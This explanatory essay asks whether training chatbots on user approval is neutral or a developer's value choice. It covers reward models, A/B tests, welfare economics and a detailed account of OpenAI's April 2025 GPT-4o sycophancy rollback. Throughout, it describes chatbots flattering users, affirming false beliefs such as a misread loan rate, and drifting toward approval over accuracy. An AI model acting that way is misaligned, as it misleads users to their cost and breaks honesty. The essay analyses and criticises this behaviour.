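# Is Training AI on User Approval a Neutral Act or the Developer's Value Choice?

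## What is a developer doing when it trains a chatbot on user approval?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a very large mathematical function that produces text piece by piece. The developer first trains the model to predict enormous quantities of existing text. The model is then fluent but makes a poor assistant, because that text contains many rude, useless and false replies alongside good ones. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer makes some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely. This requires a measure of which replies are better.

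Developers commonly judge a chatbot by whether people like it. They collect thumbs-up clicks, votes between two answers and records of who comes back the next day, then adjust the model to do better on these measures. Some hold that this merely passes on what users want. Others hold that choosing approval as the measure is itself a judgement about how a chatbot should behave, and that the developer is responsible for it. The dispute matters in practice because people sometimes approve of bad answers. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

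### From one vote to a new model

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and the model writes two responses. Response A praises the story warmly. Response B praises the opening and points out that the ending contradicts it. A hundred people read both, and 60 prefer A.

No developer can put every possible response to a vote, so it fits a reward model, which learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

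$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r* stands for a response's score. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. The formula can also be run backwards to turn a vote into a score gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. For the short story, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 in favour of A. A 90 to 10 vote would mean a gap of about 2.2. Only gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The gap also doesn't reflect voters' reasons, so a vote for A because it was kind moves the score as much as a vote for A because it was the better criticism.

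Next the model writes fresh responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers put a brake on this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the responses *y* that the model π gives to a prompt *x*. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, in which KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved. The number β sets the optimisation strength, which is how far training may move the model to raise the score. A larger β weakens the penalty and, under conditions that Shapira and colleagues derive, also amplifies flattery.

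Training too hard on approval can defeat even the developer's own purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, one of the two main measures of engagement dropped by 2.9%. Training had changed the model so much that the reward model's scores were no longer reliable, and the team afterwards took 65% as its ceiling.

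Large developers also seldom rely on a single score. OpenAI lists several training signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response, and says that their relative weighting shapes the final behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give numbers from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. They combined a helpfulness score weighted at 0.7, a safety score weighted at 0.3, and a third score that predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

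The last step is deciding whether to release the new model. In an A/B test, the developer assigns some users at random to the new model and others to the current one, then compares the two groups. Nie and colleagues typically gave each model 10% of traffic for a week. They measured breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the product) and depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). Seven of the eight versions they tested after the public launch improved on their predecessors. Han and colleagues found 9.7% more hearts with the middle weight and 28% more with the highest. The base was low, so the 28% rise took hearts only from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand messages.

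Approval is therefore both a training target and a test for release. A developer could leave every thumbs-up out of its training data and still train on approval in the wider sense, by releasing whichever candidate model users liked best.

### What counts as approval

The choices that feed this process sometimes come from paid raters instead of users. These raters compare responses according to written guidelines. The developer can check their work, but the raters judge on other people's behalf, and Han and colleagues object that their priorities may differ from those of everyday users. The guidelines also don't have to be about accuracy. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank responses by how engaging they were, and used those rankings as the main reward because users' own reactions were too noisy.

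An approval signal, by contrast, records whether users themselves liked a response. It may be a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, or a side-by-side vote between two answers. The vote fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly, but a lone heart includes no comparison with another answer, so Han and colleagues had to train their model to predict the heart itself. Ratings are also scarce. At Meta AI, users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a way of saying goodbye.

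Engagement signals measure how much people use a product, without asking them anything. Examples are session length, a return visit the next day, and, in Nie and colleagues' work, a further message within ten minutes. These signals are plentiful, but a user may send another message because they liked the last answer or because it was wrong.

Developers sometimes choose the approval signal with engagement in mind. Han and colleagues picked hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and retention does not show whether the answers served users well.

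### Sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that her loan charges 2% a month, "so about 2% a year", and asks whether she has found a bargain. The chatbot replies, "Yes, great find! You clearly have a sharp eye for money." The loan actually charges nearly 27% a year, compounded monthly.

The loan reply is sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The reply both agrees and praises, but a chatbot could do either alone. It could correct the interest rate and still overpraise the user's financial skill, or confirm the mistake without any praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it compliments the user excessively whether or not the claim is true. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes the same distinction.

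*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic when it affirms a user in a way that compromises independent reasoning or appropriate correction, so warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not qualify. A response can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. For example, cheering on a user's rash decision to resign could qualify. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, agreement with a false belief, which is much easier to count.

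The wider notion includes harder cases. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts with the user's, from social sycophancy, which may leave the judgement unchanged. On its account, whether social sycophancy is wrong depends on context. Reassurance that would be a failure in a code review may be appropriate after a funeral. Somebody has to decide which case is which, using a standard other than whether the user likes the answer, since the reply about the loan might count as a success if measured by approval alone.

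### The neutrality claim and its rival

The neutrality claim is that a developer who trains a chatbot on users' preferences imposes no values of its own. Its defenders can accept that engineers make many decisions. They argue that people want different things from a chatbot and disagree, often reasonably, about what a good answer is, and that a company has no special authority to settle the matter for them. A company that hires raters and writes their guidelines brings in its own idea of a good answer. If it trains on what users liked instead, the users supply the standard and the company only applies it, as an election official counts ballots without picking the winner.

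Han and colleagues come close to this position. They fault the usual method for optimising "proxy preferences defined by researchers rather than authentic signals of the end user". But they call hearts only a practical proxy for satisfaction and score helpfulness and safety separately, so their own system mixes user approval with other criteria. There is also a respectable case for wanting neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that a chatbot can ever be fully neutral in politics, but they grant that neutrality respects people's autonomy and suits a world in which it is hard to know who is right.

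*Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of the Stanford course material Machine Learning from Human Preferences, makes the opposing claim most bluntly, arguing that every technical choice in learning from preferences is a value choice. The chapter finds such choices at four stages: whom to ask, which patterns of preference to assume, how to weight different people, and when to override them. Its running example is an AI assistant for scientists who review one another's papers. A developer might collect more data from reviewers who write at length, assuming they are thorough. Without intending to favour professors, it would then learn mostly from the senior professor with a light teaching load and little from the postdoc who reviews at midnight after a 60-hour week.

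The example is persuasive, but the slogan is too broad. Han and colleagues processed their prompts in batches of 128, which was a technical choice. Unless it affected whose reactions counted or which behaviour prevailed, it shouldn't be called a value choice. If everything a developer does is a value choice, the term can't distinguish the choices the developer should answer for.

### Neutral in aim, in procedure, in effect

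Some of the disagreement comes from the word "neutral", which can mean several things. Political philosophers have distinguished these meanings in their long debate over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

A developer is neutral in aim if it favours no outcome, but a neutral aim can still lead to a policy that favours one. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, gives the example of legislators who establish the majority's church only because they expect it to make the state more effective, not because they believe its religion is true. Their aim is neutral between religions, although their policy favours one. Similarly, a company that lets flattery grow because flattered users return need not hold any opinion in favour of flattery. Aims are also hard to inspect because people act from several motives at once and do not always show them, as the Stanford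 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes of state officials. When a developer does declare its aim, the declaration may show that it is not neutral. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is more engagement, which is a favoured outcome even if they have no favourite style of conversation.

Neutrality in procedure means treating everyone's preferences alike. Patten's closest equivalent is "neutrality of treatment", which he illustrates with a public field that a town opens to any group for the team sport of its choice. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to use the field, so the town treats them equally even if it has many softball players and too few cricketers to ever play a game. Counting every thumbs-up once seems fair in the same way, but the developer still has to decide whether to treat clicks, people or conversations equally.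 When Nie and colleagues sampled conversations for training, they let no single character supply more than 3% of them, however popular it was. They had sensible reasons for the cap, but a plain count would have given a different sample.

Training is neutral in effect only if it advantages no group and no behaviour. Training on hearts is clearly not neutral in this sense, even though Han and colleagues counted each heart alike. The model with the highest weight on hearts became bubblier, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. But nothing else is neutral in effect either. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that the political philosopher John Rawls thought such neutrality "undoubtedly impossible", and Patten points out that even basic civil liberties make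 life harder for dull and unpopular ways of living. Training on expert raters or a written rulebook would also favour some behaviours. Unequal effects alone therefore cannot show that a developer has imposed its values.

These distinctions come from debates about governments, and they apply to AI developers more readily than the duties attached to them do. Fisher and colleagues hold that the abstract principles apply to AI developers as well. Patten, however, derives the state's duty from fairness to citizens whom it can tax and coerce, and he says that the duty does not bind individuals in the same way. Users can close the app, so it would take a further argument to show that a company owes them neutrality. But if a company claims to be neutral, it is fair to ask in which sense.

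The claim that training on user approval is neutral is most plausible as a claim about procedure. Neutrality of aim is too easy to achieve, and no one can achieve neutrality of effect. People can still dispute whether an even-handed procedure is enough when the developer chose it and could see its results.

### When a value choice belongs to the developer

That suggests a working definition in which a developer is responsible for a value choice if it chose one standard of good behaviour when others were available, and could have foreseen the consequences.

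A standard of good behaviour is the basis for counting one response as better than another, such as whether users give it more hearts or whether a qualified adviser would endorse it. Selecting a standard includes leaving a default in place. The developer need only have been able to know the results, because requiring actual knowledge would let it escape by not looking. Results that no reasonable test would have revealed are still excused.

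The batch size of 128 falls outside the definition because it is not a standard of behaviour, but the weight on hearts fits because it sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up for a warmer reception. Han and colleagues found that the helpfulness score dropped by 4% at the middle weight and by 16% at the highest. The habit of saying goodbye is a mixed case. Perhaps nobody could have predicted it from the weight alone, but once the live test had revealed it, releasing that version to everyone would have been an owned choice that included the goodbyes.

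A developer can own a choice without being to blame for it, since the decision may be a good one, and users may share responsibility for what their clicks bring about. The definition alone also does not refute the neutrality claim. Defenders of that claim can reply that the first condition fails, because a developer that follows its users' preferences lets them select the standard instead of selecting one itself.

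## Is giving people what they prefer a neutral standard?

Economists and philosophers argued over that reply long before chatbots existed. The economist John Harsanyi gave its best-known defence in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged policies by how much they add to people's total welfare, and he defined welfare by each person's own preferences. He called the underlying principle preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

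He got there partly by eliminating the alternatives. Nineteenth-century utilitarians had measured welfare by pleasure, but people often care more about achieving something than about how it will make them feel. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. The philosopher G. E. Moore had measured welfare by valuable states of mind, such as those involved in friendship and the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi replied that people do not in fact live only for such states, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should, and that Moore gave no clear way to recognise them. That leaves nobody with the standing to overrule the person whose life it is. (Harsanyi did allow one appeal, from a person's actual preferences to those she would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.)

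Economists make a related case for markets under the name of consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' purchases should determine what gets produced. If customers want white bread, the baker bakes white bread, whatever he thinks of it. Consumers know their own tastes and budgets, and they live with the results. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith objected that producers create some of the wants they serve, but the principle doesn't depend entirely on people choosing well. As Hersch notes in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, one might think that a democratic government ought to enact the people's will even if some other policy would make them better off. A company could likewise defer to its users out of respect.

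The liberal argument for neutrality is that a company serving people who disagree about how to live should not impose its own answer on them. Gabriel (2020) shares this worry in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which does not require identifying the one true morality. He rejects following users' preferences as the way to do this, although it looks like an obvious candidate.

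### The premise that economists had to supply

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics cannot establish by observation that one person gains more from a policy than another loses. Many economists took this as a reason to keep value judgements out of their science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins later protested that he had only wanted to clarify the status of such comparisons.

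Economists who still wanted to give advice needed a principle that avoided the comparisons, and they found one in the work of Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. The principle rests on the assumption that preferences are what matters, though it seems almost too weak to dispute. Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Paul Samuelson, in 1947, treated "individual preferences count" as an ethical premise that the economist has to bring to the analysis from outside. Samuelson thought that an economist could properly work out what follows from a value judgement without sharing it. On that view, it is neutral to prove that a policy is better if preferences count, but not to recommend adopting it. Harsanyi also considered the principle an ethical premise. He used it as an axiom in deriving his own theory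 and called it a "very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate".

In their introduction to the volume, Sen and Williams argue that a standard based only on preferences is less modest than it looks because, while any moral principle excludes some kinds of information, this one excludes a great deal. In their example, Mr A does not want to read a book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If only the strength of preferences matters, his wish to control her reading outranks his wish about his own. Most people would say that what she reads is her own business, but that judgment depends on rights, which the standard leaves out. They also argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, since people living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom.

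A defender of preferences might answer that freedom nobody wants is no good to anyone. That could be right, but it is an ethical claim, and making it means taking a side. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, similarly treats the choice of a notion of well-being as the basis for value judgements in this kind of economics. A chatbot's ratings exclude information in the same way, since they record that a user liked an answer but not whether it was true.

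### One flattering reply, several standards

Take the chatbot that congratulated a user on finding a loan at 2% a month, which she had taken to mean about 2% a year. Suppose she plans to borrow $5,000 and repay everything after twelve months. She expects to pay about $100 in interest, but with monthly compounding the interest would be 5,000 × (1.02¹² − 1), or about $1,341.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, divides theories of welfare into three families: those that define it by states of mind, by satisfied preferences, or by a list of goods that benefit people whatever they feel or want. How well the flattering reply serves the user's welfare depends on which definition is used.

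The reply succeeds by the user's rating, since she gives it a thumbs-up. Whether it satisfies her preferences is less clear. In the sense philosophers use, a preference is satisfied when the preferred thing happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. The user prefers a cheerful answer to a dull one, and she gets it. She also prefers a cheap loan to an expensive one, but the reply steers her towards the expensive one. A developer who only wants to give her what she prefers would still have to decide which of these preferences to serve.

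If happiness is the standard, we have to weigh one pleasant evening against the distress of owing $1,241 more than she had planned. The reply probably does badly by that standard, but if the lender turns her down, it was a good reply, because she has had a pleasant evening without the extra debt.

The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed, measures how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. By this standard the reply is poor even if the lender turns her down, because a correction would have left her better able to judge the next loan. Someone who judges welfare by a list of objective goods would agree if the list included knowledge. The reply also violates a duty of honesty, whatever its effect on her welfare, because the chatbot told her something false.

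The standards that favour correcting her in this case can conflict in others, so the developer still has a choice to make. Suppose she has already signed, cannot cancel, and asks the question late on the night before a job interview. Letting her sleep might be best for her happiness, and perhaps for her chance of getting the job. Honesty still rules out "great find", though it may allow the chatbot to leave the subject until tomorrow. Concern for her capabilities favours telling her now, so that she can start to budget. She would probably still rate the flattery highest. A developer can't design the chatbot to satisfy all of these standards, and choosing users' ratings means choosing one of them.

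### Preferences as evidence

There is a more moderate defence of preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, since people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of false beliefs, and sometimes aren't thinking of themselves at all. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), Hausman extends the denial even to informed and rational preferences. But a preference can still be evidence of welfare, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever. Hersch lists the conditions under which this evidence is good:

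1. The person has true beliefs about what the available options are.
2. She is a competent judge of what contributes to her own well-being.
3. Her choice is aimed at promoting her own well-being.

People's choices don't always show what is good for them. Someone might drink from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger has all the facts, but she isn't choosing for her own benefit.

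Users who pick the funnier of two jokes, or the clearer layout for a recipe, plausibly meet all three conditions. The borrower does not meet them, because she believes the flattering answer is also correct. Her position is common, since people often ask about things they do not know enough to judge. So on the evidential view, votes should be good evidence about tone and layout but poor evidence about specialist advice.

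Somebody still has to work out when preferences are good evidence of what benefits people. Hersch quotes Hausman's admission that an economist needs "some notion of what is good for people" before treating preferences as evidence of it. Hausman relies on platitudes that people can accept without agreeing on a theory of welfare, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that these platitudes support other measures just as well, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When those measures conflict with people's choices, the platitudes give no reason to favor the choices. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available. Fumagalli, who thinks that satisfying informed preferences does constitute welfare, adds that it is hard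 to check how reliably preferences indicate welfare without some theory of what welfare is.

Preferences are still useful despite these objections. When a person knows her options and is choosing for herself, it would be foolish to ignore what she picks. But a developer that defends approval on these grounds can no longer claim to be neutral, because it has made users' welfare its aim and must check when approval is a good guide to it.

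### Is deferring only a procedure?

A defender can also reply that deferring to users is only a procedure for settling what to do when people disagree, and involves no view of what is good for users. Some AI researchers have described their methods in these terms. Jan Leike and colleagues, in a 2018 paper quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), claimed that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supplied enough feedback.

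The claim that this standard is neutral is partly right. If a developer lets votes decide whether its chatbot should be formal or casual, it doesn't need to prefer either style, and different votes could have produced a different chatbot. A company that writes "be casual" into its guidelines, by contrast, chooses the style itself.

But a developer could also have a panel of financial advisers vote on the reply about the loan. That is also a procedure that leaves the result open until the votes are in. Users and advisers would probably reach opposite verdicts, so the developer needs some further reason to choose one procedure over the other, such as that people have authority over matters that mainly concern themselves. This is a good reason for letting users choose the tone, but it doesn't apply to the loan's annual cost, which no vote can change.

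The comparison with an election official also has a weakness, because the official counts ballots under rules that other people made, whereas the developer makes the rules too and can change them after seeing the results. Gabriel similarly argues that when systems learn values from large records of human behaviour, someone must decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. He also argues that because people can be mistaken, no record of their choices can establish by itself what a system ought to do.

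### The comparison with scientists

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about whether researchers can stay neutral by supplying the facts and leaving value judgements to others. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

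A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which means when

$$p > \frac{A}{A + R}$$

If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough to accept. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. We can estimate the probability from evidence, but how bad each mistake is depends on what people value.

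Scientists could report *p* and let other people set the threshold, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. He argued that many people may rely on the same hypothesis for different purposes, so no single threshold could suit them all. Rudner had already objected that "the probability is *p*" is itself a hypothesis, which the scientist has to accept. That doesn't seem to follow, since a scientist can be 80% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about her own confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends a repaired version for scientists who advise governments.

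Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces how earlier philosophers tried to confine values to the choice of what to investigate, and how others then found that values also enter the weighing of evidence. Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in that weighing. They may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, given the harm an error would do, but they may not replace evidence, as they would if a scientist accepted a result because she liked it.

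A developer that trains a chatbot on votes and releases it can't use Jeffrey's defence, because it acts on the votes instead of only publishing the counts and leaving others to decide what to do about them. Rudner's argument also applies to the reward model. A 60 to 40 vote produces the same score gap whether the two answers are comments on a short story or advice on the dose of a drug. A developer that trains on those gaps without adjustment is treating a mistake about the dose as no worse than a mistake about the story. It could avoid this by demanding stronger evidence before it trained on votes about medicine. That would be a value judgement, but Douglas's distinction suggests that the developer could make it without favouring the answers it happens to like.

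### How AI researchers have handled the question

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want, or ought to want. In 2020, Gabriel pointed out that this could mean at least six things.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | It may be too literal, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for |
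| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | The intention may be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows she prefers | People choose things that hurt them or others, and learn to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Rational, well-informed people can still have harmful aims |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | An act can benefit her and still be wrong, as theft can |
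| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to decide which values, and whose |

Training on approval comes closest to targeting revealed preferences, although a thumbs-up is partly a stated opinion. This target can diverge sharply from a user's intentions and interests. The borrower intended to find out whether the loan was a bargain, so correcting her would have served both her intention and her interest, but her rating would not have rewarded the correction. Gabriel favoured aligning AI with principles that people had chosen by a fair process, partly because principles can combine respect for a user's wishes with limits on harm.

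In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the practice of basing alignment on preferences, which they call preferentism. They attribute four ideas to it: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility (utility is a numerical measure of how far an outcome satisfies a person's preferences), that a system serves one person by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of options doesn't record those reasons.

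Their criticism also applies to how a developer interprets the votes. The standard model assumes that people make mistakes but tend to choose what they value more, and with two options it amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd possibility that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Ruling it out requires an assumption about people that does not come from the data. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A developer also cannot ask people about every possible pair of options, so it needs some idea of which values it is looking for before it can choose its questions.

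Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its social role, which everyone affected would negotiate. Under such norms, a good assistant corrects a client's arithmetic, so the loan reply would fail. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise care of the whole patient and physicians accurate diagnosis, and where pooling their preferences could obscure what each profession contributes. Someone would still have to decide who is affected and what counts as agreement, so the proposal would be hard to defend as neutral, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that it is. Edelman and colleagues recommend richer representations of values, but say these are still mostly theoretical.

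Most of the field has not argued for or against treating preferences as a neutral standard. Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cited any of four influential works on alignment, kept the 94 that were really about values, and had two people assess each one. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which group of people's values a system should follow. The 82% figure is partly a result of the sample, because the four starting papers are themselves mainly about training on human preferences. The 79% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The assessors agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.22.

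Researchers can leave a word undefined without claiming to be neutral, and some of these researchers were careful to say whose preferences they had used. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained the language model GPT-3 on human feedback. They wrote that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values in any broader sense.

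## What does the developer still decide once it has agreed to follow its users?

A developer that accepts all this and still follows its users has to decide what following them involves. OpenAI faced that problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two accounts within a week of withdrawing the update, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

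### The update

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers worked on the model's memory of its users, gave it fresher data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They tested these changes separately before combining them. The new reward was appealing because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

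The engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's tests without users, which it calls offline evaluations, also generally looked good.

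One check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", did raise concerns. Experienced staff spend time talking with a new model before its release, and some of them said that HH felt slightly off. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the worry never reached a formal test report. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

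Testers were uneasy about HH, an update to ChatGPT, but users were enthusiastic. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users disagreed. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

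By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. GG probably was more balanced than HH, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go further back because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

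OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

### What the users did not decide

Users' clicks helped train HH, and their reactions in the A/B test got it released. But this influence depended on several decisions that no user made.

OpenAI decided which user reactions to count. A user can click a thumb, pick one of two answers, return the next day, write a complaint, or tell the model to stop flattering her. OpenAI used the thumbs in training, and in the A/B test it looked at thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, says this was controversial because researchers did not see why it mattered. By April 2025 the return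 rate had become an important measure. A spokesperson told the New York Times that OpenAI watches it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the company's interpretation of why people return, though it may often be right.

OpenAI also decided how long after a reply to collect the user's judgment of it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The borrower whom the chatbot congratulated on her loan would probably have clicked thumbs-up that evening, but judged the same reply differently after a year of paying interest. Both judgments are hers, so a developer that has agreed to follow her must still choose between them. The later one is better informed, but slower to collect and harder to connect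 to a particular reply.

The weight on each reward matters because training pursues their total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward puts a correct reply about the loan 1 point ahead of the flattering one, while the reward from thumbs puts the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the thumbs have weight *w*, the correct reply leads overall by

$$1 - 2w$$

At a weight of 0.4, the correction still scores 0.2 higher than the flattering reply, so training makes the correction more likely. At any weight above 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, even though nobody has changed the primary reward.

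Several small changes can have the same effect. Suppose that another change to the model's training takes 0.3 off the correct reply's lead. That is harmless on its own, because it leaves a lead of 0.7. Combined with thumbs at a weight of 0.4, it gives 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, and training now pushes towards flattery. OpenAI thinks something similar happened, in that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually but together they may have pushed the model towards flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that they had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

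OpenAI also decided which tests could stop a launch. Its safety evaluations could, and these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception more to track progress than to block a release. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022. Users' approval of a model was therefore not enough to guarantee its launch, because OpenAI had decided in advance which concerns could override that approval.

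Finally, OpenAI had to settle the disagreement between the A/B results and the testers. It could have delayed the launch to find out why the testers were uneasy, or offered HH first to volunteers. Users had rated replies, chosen between answers, and come back or stayed away, but those reactions don't show whether they thought HH should become the default for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The people who complained after the launch were users too, and OpenAI again decided how much their complaints should count against the earlier reactions.

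### Was it just an engineering mistake?

OpenAI could reply that the episode was an engineering failure and isn't evidence of its values. Two weeks before the update, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. A reply that only praises the poem counts as a violation because it doesn't point out that the haiku lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A company that writes rules this specific seems to mean them, and its failure to make a model follow them doesn't show that it wanted a sycophantic model.

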